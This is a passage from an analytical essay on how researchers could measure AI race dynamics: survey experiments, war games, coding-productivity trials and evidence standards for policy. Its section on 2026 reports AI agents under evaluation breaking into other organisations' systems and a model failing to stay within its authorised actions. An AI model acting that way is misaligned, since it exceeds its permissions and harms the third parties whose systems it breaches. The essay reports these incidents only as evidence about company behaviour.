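Researchers could estimate μ from two quantities measured in months, the typical gap between the two leading developers and the time full precautions would take. In the two-team model, the average gap in capability is μ/3, on a scale where full precautions set a team back by 1. If the gap averages 6 months and full precautions take 9 months, μ is 2. With maximum enmity and no information, both teams would then choose complete safety. If the precautions take 18 months, μ is 1 and both teams would choose a safety level of 0.5. This assumes that both developers currently take similar precautions, since otherwise the gap would partly reflect how careful each one is.

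To estimate m, researchers could record how often the developer that is ahead reaches the next milestone first. If a developer with a lead of 0.1 on the model's scale does so 60 per cent of the time, m is about 4; if it does so 73 per cent of the time, m is about 10. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, these values fall on opposite sides of the point where disclosure becomes dangerous. Distinguishing the two rates by the usual statistical standards, however, would take roughly a hundred independent milestones. Ordinary product releases could supply that many, but they may be a poor guide to a race for a decisive military technology.

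Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that m is hard to quantify and suggest looking at how confident officials and scientists sound about their progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, which suggests that nobody could then have known how much a small lead was worth. Statements by officials and scientists measure only what people believe about m, though a government acts on its beliefs.

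Enmity is also partly a matter of belief, so interviewers could ask officials what chance of a shared disaster they would accept to prevent a rival's safe success. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an official who values their own country's success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e would accept a chance of up to e. Officials might exaggerate to sound resolute, but even rough answers could distinguish an e of 0.2 from one of 0.9.

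Causal empiricists could contribute most by measuring the trade-off between safety and performance. A developer with many internal projects could randomly assign some of them an extra round of safety testing, then compare their delays, performance and failures with those of the rest. If the tested projects finished later and performed no better, that would give some support to the minus sign in c − s, which assumes that safety reduces performance. If they finished just as soon and performed better, that assumption would be in doubt, at least for ordinary projects. The developer could also record whether teams used safer tools to attempt riskier things, as direct evidence on risk compensation.

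## Whether survey experiments and war games can supply the missing data

Measurements inside AI companies could show how developers behave in ordinary competition, but not what a government would do at the decisive stage of a race. Researchers can simulate that stage, which has never happened, by describing it to survey respondents or asking people to act it out in a game. How useful the results are depends on whether the groups being compared differ in only one way and on how closely the setting resembles the real event.

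### What people say in a survey

Like the postcard experiment on voting, a survey experiment relies on random assignment, and it identifies the effect of a text on opinions at that moment. In GovAI's experiment on an AI arms race, part of Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the plain warning about war reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. But respondents mostly did not treat investing in military AI and cooperating with China as alternatives. The correlation between their answers to the two questions was only −0.05, so a person's view on one barely predicted their view on the other. The survey did not make respondents choose between the two, as a leader in a crisis might have to.

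The effect of a message may also change as opinions change. When Zhang and Dafoe asked randomly chosen respondents to rate AI research in either the United States or China, 46 per cent rated the United States above average or best in the world, and 52 per cent said the same of China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked Americans to compare the two countries directly. Three times as many named China as more advanced as named the United States, though many were unsure. The questions differ too much to show a trend. Still, a warning about falling behind might affect people differently if they already believe their country is behind.

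More recently, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested preferences about regulation with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between two proposals whose features the researchers vary at random. They ran it in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or to technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

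Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The gaps on the other two features were about a quarter as large. The 12-point gap probably understates how strongly respondents preferred safety when the two proposals had different objectives. If the researchers drew each feature independently for each proposal, both proposals had the same objective in half the pairs. In the other half, respondents would have chosen the safety-first proposal about 62 per cent of the time.

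Respondents in the two leading AI powers did not share the preference for international regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. An agreement to slow an AI race would need both countries.

These are good estimates of public preferences, but they reveal little about leaders under pressure, because respondents do not have to wait for a rival's reply or live with the results of their answers. Americans in the study preferred safety, while Lundgren and Tallberg describe their government's approach as favouring innovation, so public preferences do not reliably predict policy even in calm conditions. Respondents with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs also favoured safety less strongly than others, and national leaders may differ even more from the public. Surveys on military AI, such as *Beyond Killer Robots*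 (2026), for which Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in nine countries, have the same limitation.

### A race between two players

Players in a simple game at least have an opponent. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who chose in each round between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved her 1.5 steps and gave her a larger immediate payoff, but it raised her risk of a setback if she won or tied the race. A player who always chose unsafe development faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on her group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

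Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher. They found no difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if her opponent had just done so, enough to raise a 50 per cent probability to about 65 per cent. The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, those further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe, but this result only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe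 development against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

The designers set the maximum risk, but players' positions in the race depended on their own earlier choices, so players who were behind may have differed from those ahead in other ways, such as how cautious they were. The designers could avoid this problem by giving one player in each pair a head start of random size. That would also address, at least for this game, Dafoe's question about whether races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. An important difference would remain, because a setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

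### The case for war games

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that political scientists can use war games to study rare events and decisions that are hard to observe. They define a war game by its human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules that limit them, and outcomes that depend on what they do. The scenario need not involve a war, and researchers have suggested using war games to study natural disasters and economic cooperation.

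Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, explains that Lin-Greenberg and colleagues base their case for war games on ecological validity, the extent to which people behave in a test as they would in the real world. They expect more of it from a war game than from a survey because players become absorbed in the game, may be experienced officials, and have to deal with one another and with the consequences of their own decisions. Researchers can also run experiments by including a particular feature in some war games and leaving it out of others. If a crisis game with a hotline between the teams ends in war less often than the same game without one, the hotline is a plausible cause.

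Letting war game players do anything they think of may absorb them more, but their choices also make the games less alike, which makes it harder to attribute a later difference to the hotline. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) note in *Wargaming as a Methodology* that the guild-like communities around war games have often resisted advances in social science.

Tecott, then at the U.S. Naval War College, admired the article but doubted that war games are realistic enough to support conclusions about real crises. Nobody can reproduce the stress of a decision that might kill millions. Players may also be responding to the particular story that led to the crisis, or misjudging how an adversary thinks. Adjudicators, who decide what follows from the players' moves, often work quickly and out of sight, and may steer a game towards the lesson they want to teach. Andrew Reddie's slides from ISODARCO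 (2024), a school on disarmament, list the difference between elite and ordinary players as an open question.

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues recommend using games to explain behaviour rather than predict it. Tecott found this too modest. She argued that if repeated games show that a hotline makes war less likely, researchers should adjust their expectations about real crises, though only in terms of probability.

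### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

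Two teams play governments, typically the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years:

1. The teams negotiate, and each chooses up to two policy actions, such as imposing a blockade or signing a treaty.
2. Each team divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", which shows which advances depend on which. It can keep its research or its policy actions secret.
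3. A facilitator works out the results of everyone's choices together, using the teams' scores for military, cyber and soft power, and often a roll of the dice.
4. If a team deploys "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, another roll helps decide whether the system is safe.

In the games, companies usually raced one another while telling governments how important safety was. Teams spied constantly, and a side that was about to lose often attacked the leader. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the game rules relevant to each recurring pattern, and several of these rules do much to produce the pattern.

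| Recurring pattern | Rule that encourages it |
|---|---|
| Governments react too late | New technologies cause problems unless governments act early |
| China nationalises AI companies more easily | American attempts have to pass extra checks |
| American elections disrupt long-term plans | An election takes place every two turns, and dice help decide it |
| Teams break agreements | The facilitator may secretly ask each team whether it will comply or defect |

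The wording of a pattern can also make it sound stronger than it is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least one team usually broke an agreement. But this would happen in 59 per cent of games even if each of four teams independently complied 80 per cent of the time.

One result depends less on the game's rules. No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. If 40 independent games had each offered it once, the true rate of delay would probably be below about 7 per cent, but that figure applies only to people playing this game. Teams often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn, when waiting could not benefit them later in the game. A government that delayed would experience the consequences, good or bad. Players sometimes agreed to pause development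 earlier in the game, and those games often ended better.

Players from Europe and the United States usually portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. This is evidence about how Western players imagine China's leaders, who may behave differently.

The same three people designed the game, ran it, supplied the recollections and co-wrote the paper. They had completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They write that running the games made them much more worried about a military conflict over AI, but they had written the rules and judged the players' actions, so some of what they learned may have come from their own earlier assumptions. They acknowledge these biases and want other teams to build similar games. They also describe the game as mainly a teaching tool, and it may well be a good one, since a player who has just lost a race because of a stolen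 model is likely to remember the importance of security.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", a structured set of policies players could use to govern AI. They left games with this feature out of the analysis. Comparing those games with the others would have given a rough idea of how much the rules shaped the results, though only random assignment could have separated the effect of the new rule from the effects of other changes since 2020.

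### Experts and language models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Schneider, who had helped make the case for war games in 2022, was one of the researchers. The teams advised an American president during a fictional confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan in 2026. The researchers randomly varied how accurate a new AI-enabled weapon was and how well its crew had been trained. In the second move, the weapon had misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia, and the researchers randomly varied whether China sought to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

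China's behaviour affected the experts' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. With only 48 teams, the researchers could have missed a considerable effect. If 24 teams received each version and about half would normally choose a given action, a difference smaller than about 28 percentage points would usually not be statistically significant.

The researchers gave every team the same second move to keep the comparison controlled. The president used the weapon whatever the team had advised, so players did not face the consequences of their own first decision. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues list having players face such consequences among their four reasons for trusting war games.

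Lamparth and colleagues also gave the game to three language models from OpenAI. They ran 80 simulated games for each configuration, in which one model wrote the discussion among six imaginary players. The table shows how many of the 21 possible actions each model chose about as often as the experts did, and how often teams acted aggressively in the second move.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by experts | Aggressive after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move |
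|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

Which model seems most like the human experts depends on the measure. GPT-3.5 matched them on the most actions, but GPT-4 was closest in how often it turned aggressive after a calm start. A match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. For an action that half the teams chose, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points could still count as a match.

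The simulated discussions were much less realistic. Players rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the actions they chose. If these models cannot represent such extreme differences in character, they are a poor guide to how a cautious president and a reckless one would behave.

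Newer models may hold better discussions, but researchers would still have to check them against people. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) argues that simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. In its simulated nuclear crisis, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders, and none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Results can also depend heavily on the choice of model. In tests reported in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when playing the United States.

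Running more simulations does not remove the need for human data. With only 48 human teams, Lamparth and colleagues could not have reliably detected a gap smaller than about 14 points on such an action, even with a million simulated games. For a race to transformative AI, there is no record of real leaders' decisions to check simulations against. Simulated players would, however, be direct evidence of how relying on language models for advice in a crisis might mislead governments.

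### Getting more of both

Survey researchers can usually be confident about what caused a difference between their groups, but taking a survey is very different from being in a crisis. The designers of Intelligence Rising created a game closer to a real race, with rivals, secrets and broken promises, but they can't tell which feature produced which result. Researchers could narrow this gap by making surveys more realistic or games more controlled.

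Survey researchers could recruit officials and their advisers, set a short deadline, and pass each person's answer to another participant who has to respond. They could still assign information at random. War game organizers could keep the scenario fixed and vary one rule, such as whether teams may inspect each other's laboratories. The person judging the moves should not know which result the researchers expect, and someone who did not design the game should record what happened.

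The main obstacle is the number of games and players a study would need. If teams deployed an unsafe system in 75 per cent of games without inspections and in 50 per cent of games with them, researchers would need about 58 games of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Intelligence Rising's facilitators took nearly four years to run 43 games. At ten players a game, the study would also need more than a thousand people, and few of them could be senior officials. Shorter games would help, and researchers could use language models to try out many rules before choosing one to test on people.

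Researchers could also test the same treatment in increasingly realistic settings. They might give one side a random head start in a two-player game, then in games with students, and finally in a smaller number of games with officials. If a narrow lead made players less careful in all three settings, it would be more reasonable to expect the same of governments. If the effect disappeared among officials, the simple game would be a poor guide to how officials behave.

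Researchers could also check war games against real decisions. Before a company releases a powerful model, people who work at rival companies could play out their employers' response, and researchers could seal the results until the rivals had acted. Historians could use the archived games that Lin-Greenberg and colleagues recommend studying to compare what Cold War officials did as players with what governments did in similar crises. If the players were much more aggressive, researchers could estimate that bias and allow for it when they interpret games about AI.

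## Whether good evidence can arrive before decisions are made

Testing the effect of laboratory inspections would take 116 games, or about ten years at the pace of the Intelligence Rising games. The last players would be familiar with very different AI systems than the first players were, and governments might have to decide about inspections long before the results came out.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

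The political scientist Kevin Munger calls this a problem of temporal validity, the form of external validity that matters when people apply a finding in the future. He points out that there is always a delay before people apply a finding, but it does little harm where things change slowly.

A researcher who applies a result from one city to another can measure how the two differ, for instance in income or age, and adjust for it. But the future may differ from the past in something that did not exist when the researcher collected the data. Munger gives the example of censorship, where nobody before the mid-2000s could have estimated how smartphones alter its effects, because no case included them. Once enough people in the Middle East had phones with cameras and internet access, regimes could no longer secure favourable coverage through censorship.

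More data of the same kind would not have solved this problem. Cyrus Samii and two colleagues used census data from 166 combinations of country and year to study how the sex of a family's first two children affects whether the parents have more. Munger reports that models built on more than 50 of these combinations could generally predict the effect in others without bias. But if a country began to enforce a strict two-child limit, the effect there would fall to zero, regardless of the effect measured in earlier data.

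Knowledge goes out of date faster in some subjects than in others. Western scholars spent decades learning to interpret the Soviet Union's secretive communications, and much of that skill became useless after 1989. Munger argues that social science has succeeded where researchers learned faster than their subject changed, and that researchers studying online behaviour no longer learn fast enough. *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* discusses what Munger considers the most ambitious social science of social media so far, a partnership between Meta and seventeen independent academics. They ran experiments around the 2020 American election and published the first results in 2023.

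A quick, rough study can therefore be more useful than a slow, precise one. Suppose two teams collect data today on how much time an AI tool saves. The first reports after 2 months with a standard error (the typical size of its statistical error) of 10 percentage points, and the second after 18 months with a standard error of 3. The true effect drifts up or down by about 4 points a month. If the errors and monthly changes are all independent, their squares add, so the typical error at the time of reporting is √(10² + 2 × 4²), or about 11 points, for the first team and √(3² + 18 × 4²), or about 17, for the second. If the effect drifted by only 1 point a month, the errors would be about 10 and 5, and the slow study would be much better.

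Researchers rarely know the rate of drift in advance. *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization* derives limits on how much the uncertainty about a causal estimate grows over time, but these limits depend on what the researcher assumes.

In a later article, Munger expressed the difficulty as a contradiction. External validity requires knowledge of the target setting, but that setting is in the future, which nobody can know. Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, reply that this is troubling only if the sole purpose of research is to carry an exact causal estimate forward. They borrow an example from the economist Herbert Simon, who described germ theory as advice to look for a microorganism whenever a disease appears. This advice is useful even though it is often wrong.

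Jang and colleagues add that social change often comes from people adapting to incentives, which researchers can study. For example, publishing hospitals' surgical death rates seems to have led to worse outcomes for sicker patients, partly because hospitals could improve their figures by treating healthier ones. Researchers can similarly expect AI companies to tune their models to well-known tests. It is much harder to predict what those models will be able to do in a year, as the 2022 forecasting tournament showed.

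### Two trials of AI coding tools

Research on AI and programming shows how quickly a careful result can become outdated. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years.

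Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers usually recorded their screens and reported how long they had spent. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin toss, AI could not appear to raise productivity just by producing longer code or splitting the same work into more pieces.

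Across the 246 tasks, developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Economics experts had predicted a reduction of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts 38 per cent.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, had found that 96 Google engineers completed a complex task in about 21 per cent less time with AI. Both results may be right. Becker and colleagues found evidence that AI slowed their developers partly because the developers knew their projects well and the projects were large and complex. They warned that the result might not apply to other settings or future models. Paradis and colleagues likewise wrote that they could not assume their effect, found with Google's tools in the summer of 2024, would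 hold for other tools or later dates.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It published its estimates in February 2026 (METR 2026). A negative estimate means that AI saved time.

| Trial | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
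| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new estimates unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among the developers METR surveyed, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. The lower pay probably made both problems worse.

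Suppose, for example, that 100 tasks would each take an hour without AI, and that AI saves 3 minutes on 60 of them and 36 minutes on the other 40. AI then reduces the total time by 27 per cent. If developers hold back 30 of those 40 tasks from the study, AI reduces the time for the remaining 70 by only 13 per cent. Assigning tasks by coin toss still produces a valid estimate for those 70, but not for the developers' work as a whole.

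Other problems affected the comparison between tasks with and without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers give up on the longest of these tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is. Some developers also did unrelated work while an AI agent worked on a task, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

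The change from a 19 per cent slowdown to an 18 per cent time saving is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, and the tools, pay and choice of tasks also changed between the trials. METR believes, largely from conversations with developers, that they gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

Developers in the first trial badly misjudged how much AI had helped them, and this finding has held up better than the trial's main estimate. METR cites it as a reason to be wary of the very high time savings that some now report. This is the kind of rough lesson that Jang and colleagues defend, though developers may judge AI's help more accurately as they gain experience.

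METR is considering several new designs. It could run shorter experiments with higher pay, or it could choose the tasks itself, though they would then be less like ordinary work. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person used AI for all tasks or none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join.

Safety researchers have similar difficulties with trials of whether AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run "human uplift" studies, most of which compared people with and without access to AI. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed concerned misuse by attackers. A company may update its model during a study, and AI is now so common in everyday work that it is hard to define a control group without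 it. One proposed solution is to use one fixed version of the model throughout. This would protect the comparison, but the results might describe a model that people no longer use.

### How much evidence governments should wait for

Narayanan was one of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), whose lead author was the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani. They argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" measures. They proposed four milestones:

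1. a classification of AI risks
2. research on marginal risk, meaning how much AI adds to each risk
3. a classification of possible policies
4. a blueprint that matches policies to different conditions in society

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the evidence they are waiting for. Companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, but Microsoft never published a report on the causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. Existing evidence also reveals little about unprecedented disasters. For example, the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before its tenth launch ended in an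 explosion.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these usually cost less and produce information.

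They list 15 such measures, including a register of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. Paskov and colleagues note that California and New York have since passed laws that require public reporting of safety evaluations.

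The two groups agree on more than their exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policies, and a duty to report incidents is hardly one. They supported registration, evaluation and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues object that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in this work, and that nobody could tell when the group's milestones had been met.

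Bommasani and others revised their argument in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, July 2025), where they called for policy to help generate evidence as well as draw on it. Bommasani and Casper both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Its interim version warned that researchers always study AI in settings that differ from the changing ones in which people use it.

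They could still disagree about when a government may stop a company from releasing a model if no one has yet observed the harm. Better reporting would not settle this, because the answer depends partly on what would be lost by acting and by waiting, as the earlier argument about thresholds showed.

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. These examples show that an industry can abuse a demand for evidence. But the danger in them turned out to be real, and estimating how often such demands are mistaken would also require counting the technologies that caused alarm and proved harmless. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to examine the article closely,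 but they do not refute it.

Reporting rules could also distort the information they are meant to provide. Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare a company's safety documents with those of its peers, so that companies compete to follow the best practices. But staff who know that a document may determine the outcome of a lawsuit could write it mainly to protect the company. Similarly, publishing death rates seems to have encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. Independent assessors would reduce this problem if they could see the original test results.

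Munger's work offers a different reason to start keeping records early. The Pew Research Center began asking about social media well before its importance for politics was obvious, and scholars have since cited those surveys thousands of times. Researchers who realise only later that a question matters cannot go back and collect the data. Munger also thinks that keeping descriptive data up to date is much cheaper than repeating causal studies.

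### What AI companies did in 2026

The conduct of AI companies in 2026 gives some evidence on whether competition erodes safety. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it rewrote its policy for managing the risks of its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This change fits the claim well, because Anthropic made its caution depend on its lead, much as the leader does in one of the race models.

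Competing AI companies later gave up some training time for safety, contrary to a simple version of the claim, in which they never do. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic, which had found that its own models had breached three organisations during tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

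In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

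The pauses show that a company in a race will sometimes give up time for safety, but they don't rule out an effect of competition, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without rivals. In the notation used for the postcard experiment, Y(1) is the length of OpenAI's August pause with close competitors, two weeks, and Y(0) is how long it would have paused without them. If Y(0) was two months, competition removed most of the pause. If it was also two weeks, competition made no difference. If OpenAI would not have paused at all, competition made it more cautious, perhaps because customers could have left for a rival they trusted more.

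Companies' public support for pacing is even harder to interpret. A company that wants to slow down but is afraid to do so alone has good reason to call for coordination, and so does a leading company that wants its rivals to stop catching up. Amodei's proposal and Altman's reply are therefore compatible with the theory that competition erodes safety.

Anthropic's February policy is also ambiguous evidence. Anthropic may have changed it partly for reasons unrelated to competition, such as believing the old rule was unworkable. A written policy does not determine what a company will do in a particular case. Anthropic paused some of its training six months later, though this was a much smaller step than a halt to development.

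Researchers cannot use these few cases to isolate the effect of competition. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work after their models had broken into other organisations. They may have been responding to the danger, to public embarrassment or to the prospect of regulation. Competition was intense throughout, so there is no comparable period in which either company faced less of it. The pauses also happened in the same industry within a few weeks of each other, so they are not independent cases.

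Most of the information about the pauses also comes from the companies. A company has reason to announce that it stopped for safety, but little reason to announce that it carried on after a worrying test. If companies carried on in nine cases out of ten, outsiders might hear mainly about the tenth. The companies paused some training but not all their work, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much this delayed the next model.

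### Records that could separate the explanations

To find out how competition affects companies' decisions, researchers would need records of routine decisions as well as dramatic ones. Before testing a major model, a company could record how long it planned to test and which results would delay the release. It could then log every change to the plan, with the date, the reason, and what the people who approved it knew about rivals. The log should include decisions to carry on after a bad result. An outside body would have to hold dated copies so that nobody could rewrite the plan afterwards. Embedded evaluators could do this. Anthropic has committed to admitting them, and Altman has pledged that OpenAI will too.

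Inspectors could check an announced pause against records of computing use, which are among the 15 measures on Casper and colleagues' list. If a company says it stopped a type of training for two weeks, the computing power used for it should have fallen. The records would also show whether the company moved its chips to another model.

Researchers could use the logs to study how companies change their testing when a rival unexpectedly releases a stronger model. Suppose companies cut an average of 8 days from their planned tests when a rival's release comes during testing, and 2 days when it does not. If the timing of the release is unrelated to how the tests are going, the 6-day difference estimates the effect of sudden competitive pressure. Researchers would have to account for events that affect the whole industry, such as a new law or a widely reported break-in. The estimate would also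 cover only sudden pressure, since companies that always expect competition may already have planned shorter tests.

A reporting rule could create a useful comparison. If a government required independent assessments only for models that cost more than a certain amount to develop, researchers could compare models just above the threshold with models just below it, as they compare narrow winners with narrow losers in elections. The comparison would fail if companies kept their spending slightly below the threshold to avoid assessment. An unusual number of models just under the threshold would suggest that this was happening.

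All these designs need more cases than 2026 has provided. If the number of days cut from testing typically varied by about 10 between models, researchers would need about 44 models in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6-day difference. Only a few companies build the most advanced systems, so collecting that many cases could take years, and by then the earliest might no longer describe how those companies behave. Researchers could shorten the wait by including smaller updates to existing models. They could also publish a provisional estimate every few months, giving older cases less weight, so that governments could use the results before the full study was complete.

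## Whether either side's standards have distorted what gets studied

Each side in the dispute over AI risk thinks the other has drawn researchers towards the wrong questions. Defenders of forward-looking research complain that political scientists study whatever causal effects they can identify. Critics of AI risk research say it follows the fears of a small group and the money of a few rich donors.

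Each side's complaint combines three claims: that the other field's standards affect which questions its members study, that this selection does harm by leaving important questions unanswered, and that the critics' own standards would select better ones. A count of published work can support only the first claim. Showing harm also requires an estimate of what we would have learned by studying the neglected questions, and showing that the critics' standards are better requires comparing the two sets of standards.

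### Twenty years of political science journals

Torreblanca and colleagues compiled the fullest record of what political scientists publish. They used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to classify 91,632 articles published in 156 journals between 2003 and 2023. The model first classified each article by whether it analysed quantitative data. It then labelled the aim of each quantitative article as descriptive, explanatory or predictive, and recorded the research design of the explanatory ones. In samples that people also coded, the model was right 98 per cent of the time about whether an article was quantitative and 73 per cent of the time about its research design.

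Design-based studies rose from 15 to 40 per cent of explanatory quantitative articles over the period, while model-based studies fell from 57 to 39 per cent. Survey experiments made up 44 per cent of the design-based studies in 2023. Without them, the design-based share would have risen only from 12 to 27 per cent.

Survey experiments have become more common, as we would expect if researchers chose questions they could study with randomised experiments. But cost may explain much of the growth, since online platforms let researchers run experiments cheaply on large samples. If stricter standards alone had driven the change, field experiments and studies that use a threshold, such as a close election, should have grown more. Field experiments are expensive and remain uncommon, and threshold studies account for only about 2 per cent of explanatory quantitative articles.

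Political scientists also have a professional reason to prefer design-based work. Design-based articles published in 2007 had received about 15 more citations each than model-based ones after 16 years. Those published in 2011 had the same advantage after 11 years. Torreblanca and colleagues warn that this advantage may reflect differences in topic or quality. When they controlled for subfield, journal and year, the advantage remained but was smaller for recent articles. Even if the design does not cause the extra citations, a young scholar who notices the pattern may choose design-based work because of it.

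Only 240 articles in 21 years were predictive, about 0.6 per cent of the quantitative ones. An article usually counted as predictive only if it tested its forecasts on data it had not used to build them. A scenario or a formal model of an AI race would not have counted, because Torreblanca and colleagues' model labelled the aims of quantitative articles only. They also did not check these labels against human coders. If the model had missed one predictive article for every hundred quantitative articles, it would have missed about 380. Even then, less than 2 per cent of quantitative articles would have been predictive, so predictive quantitative work is clearly rare.

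### Why the figures do not show a takeover

Across the whole period, 59 per cent of the articles were not quantitative at all. The quantitative share grew to about 48 per cent in 2023, but it varies greatly between subfields.

| Subfield in 2023 | Quantitative share of all articles | Design-based share of explanatory quantitative articles | The same without survey experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| American politics | 84% | 52% | 31% |
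| Comparative politics | 57% | 38% | 27.5% |
| International relations | 27% | 43% | 28.5% |

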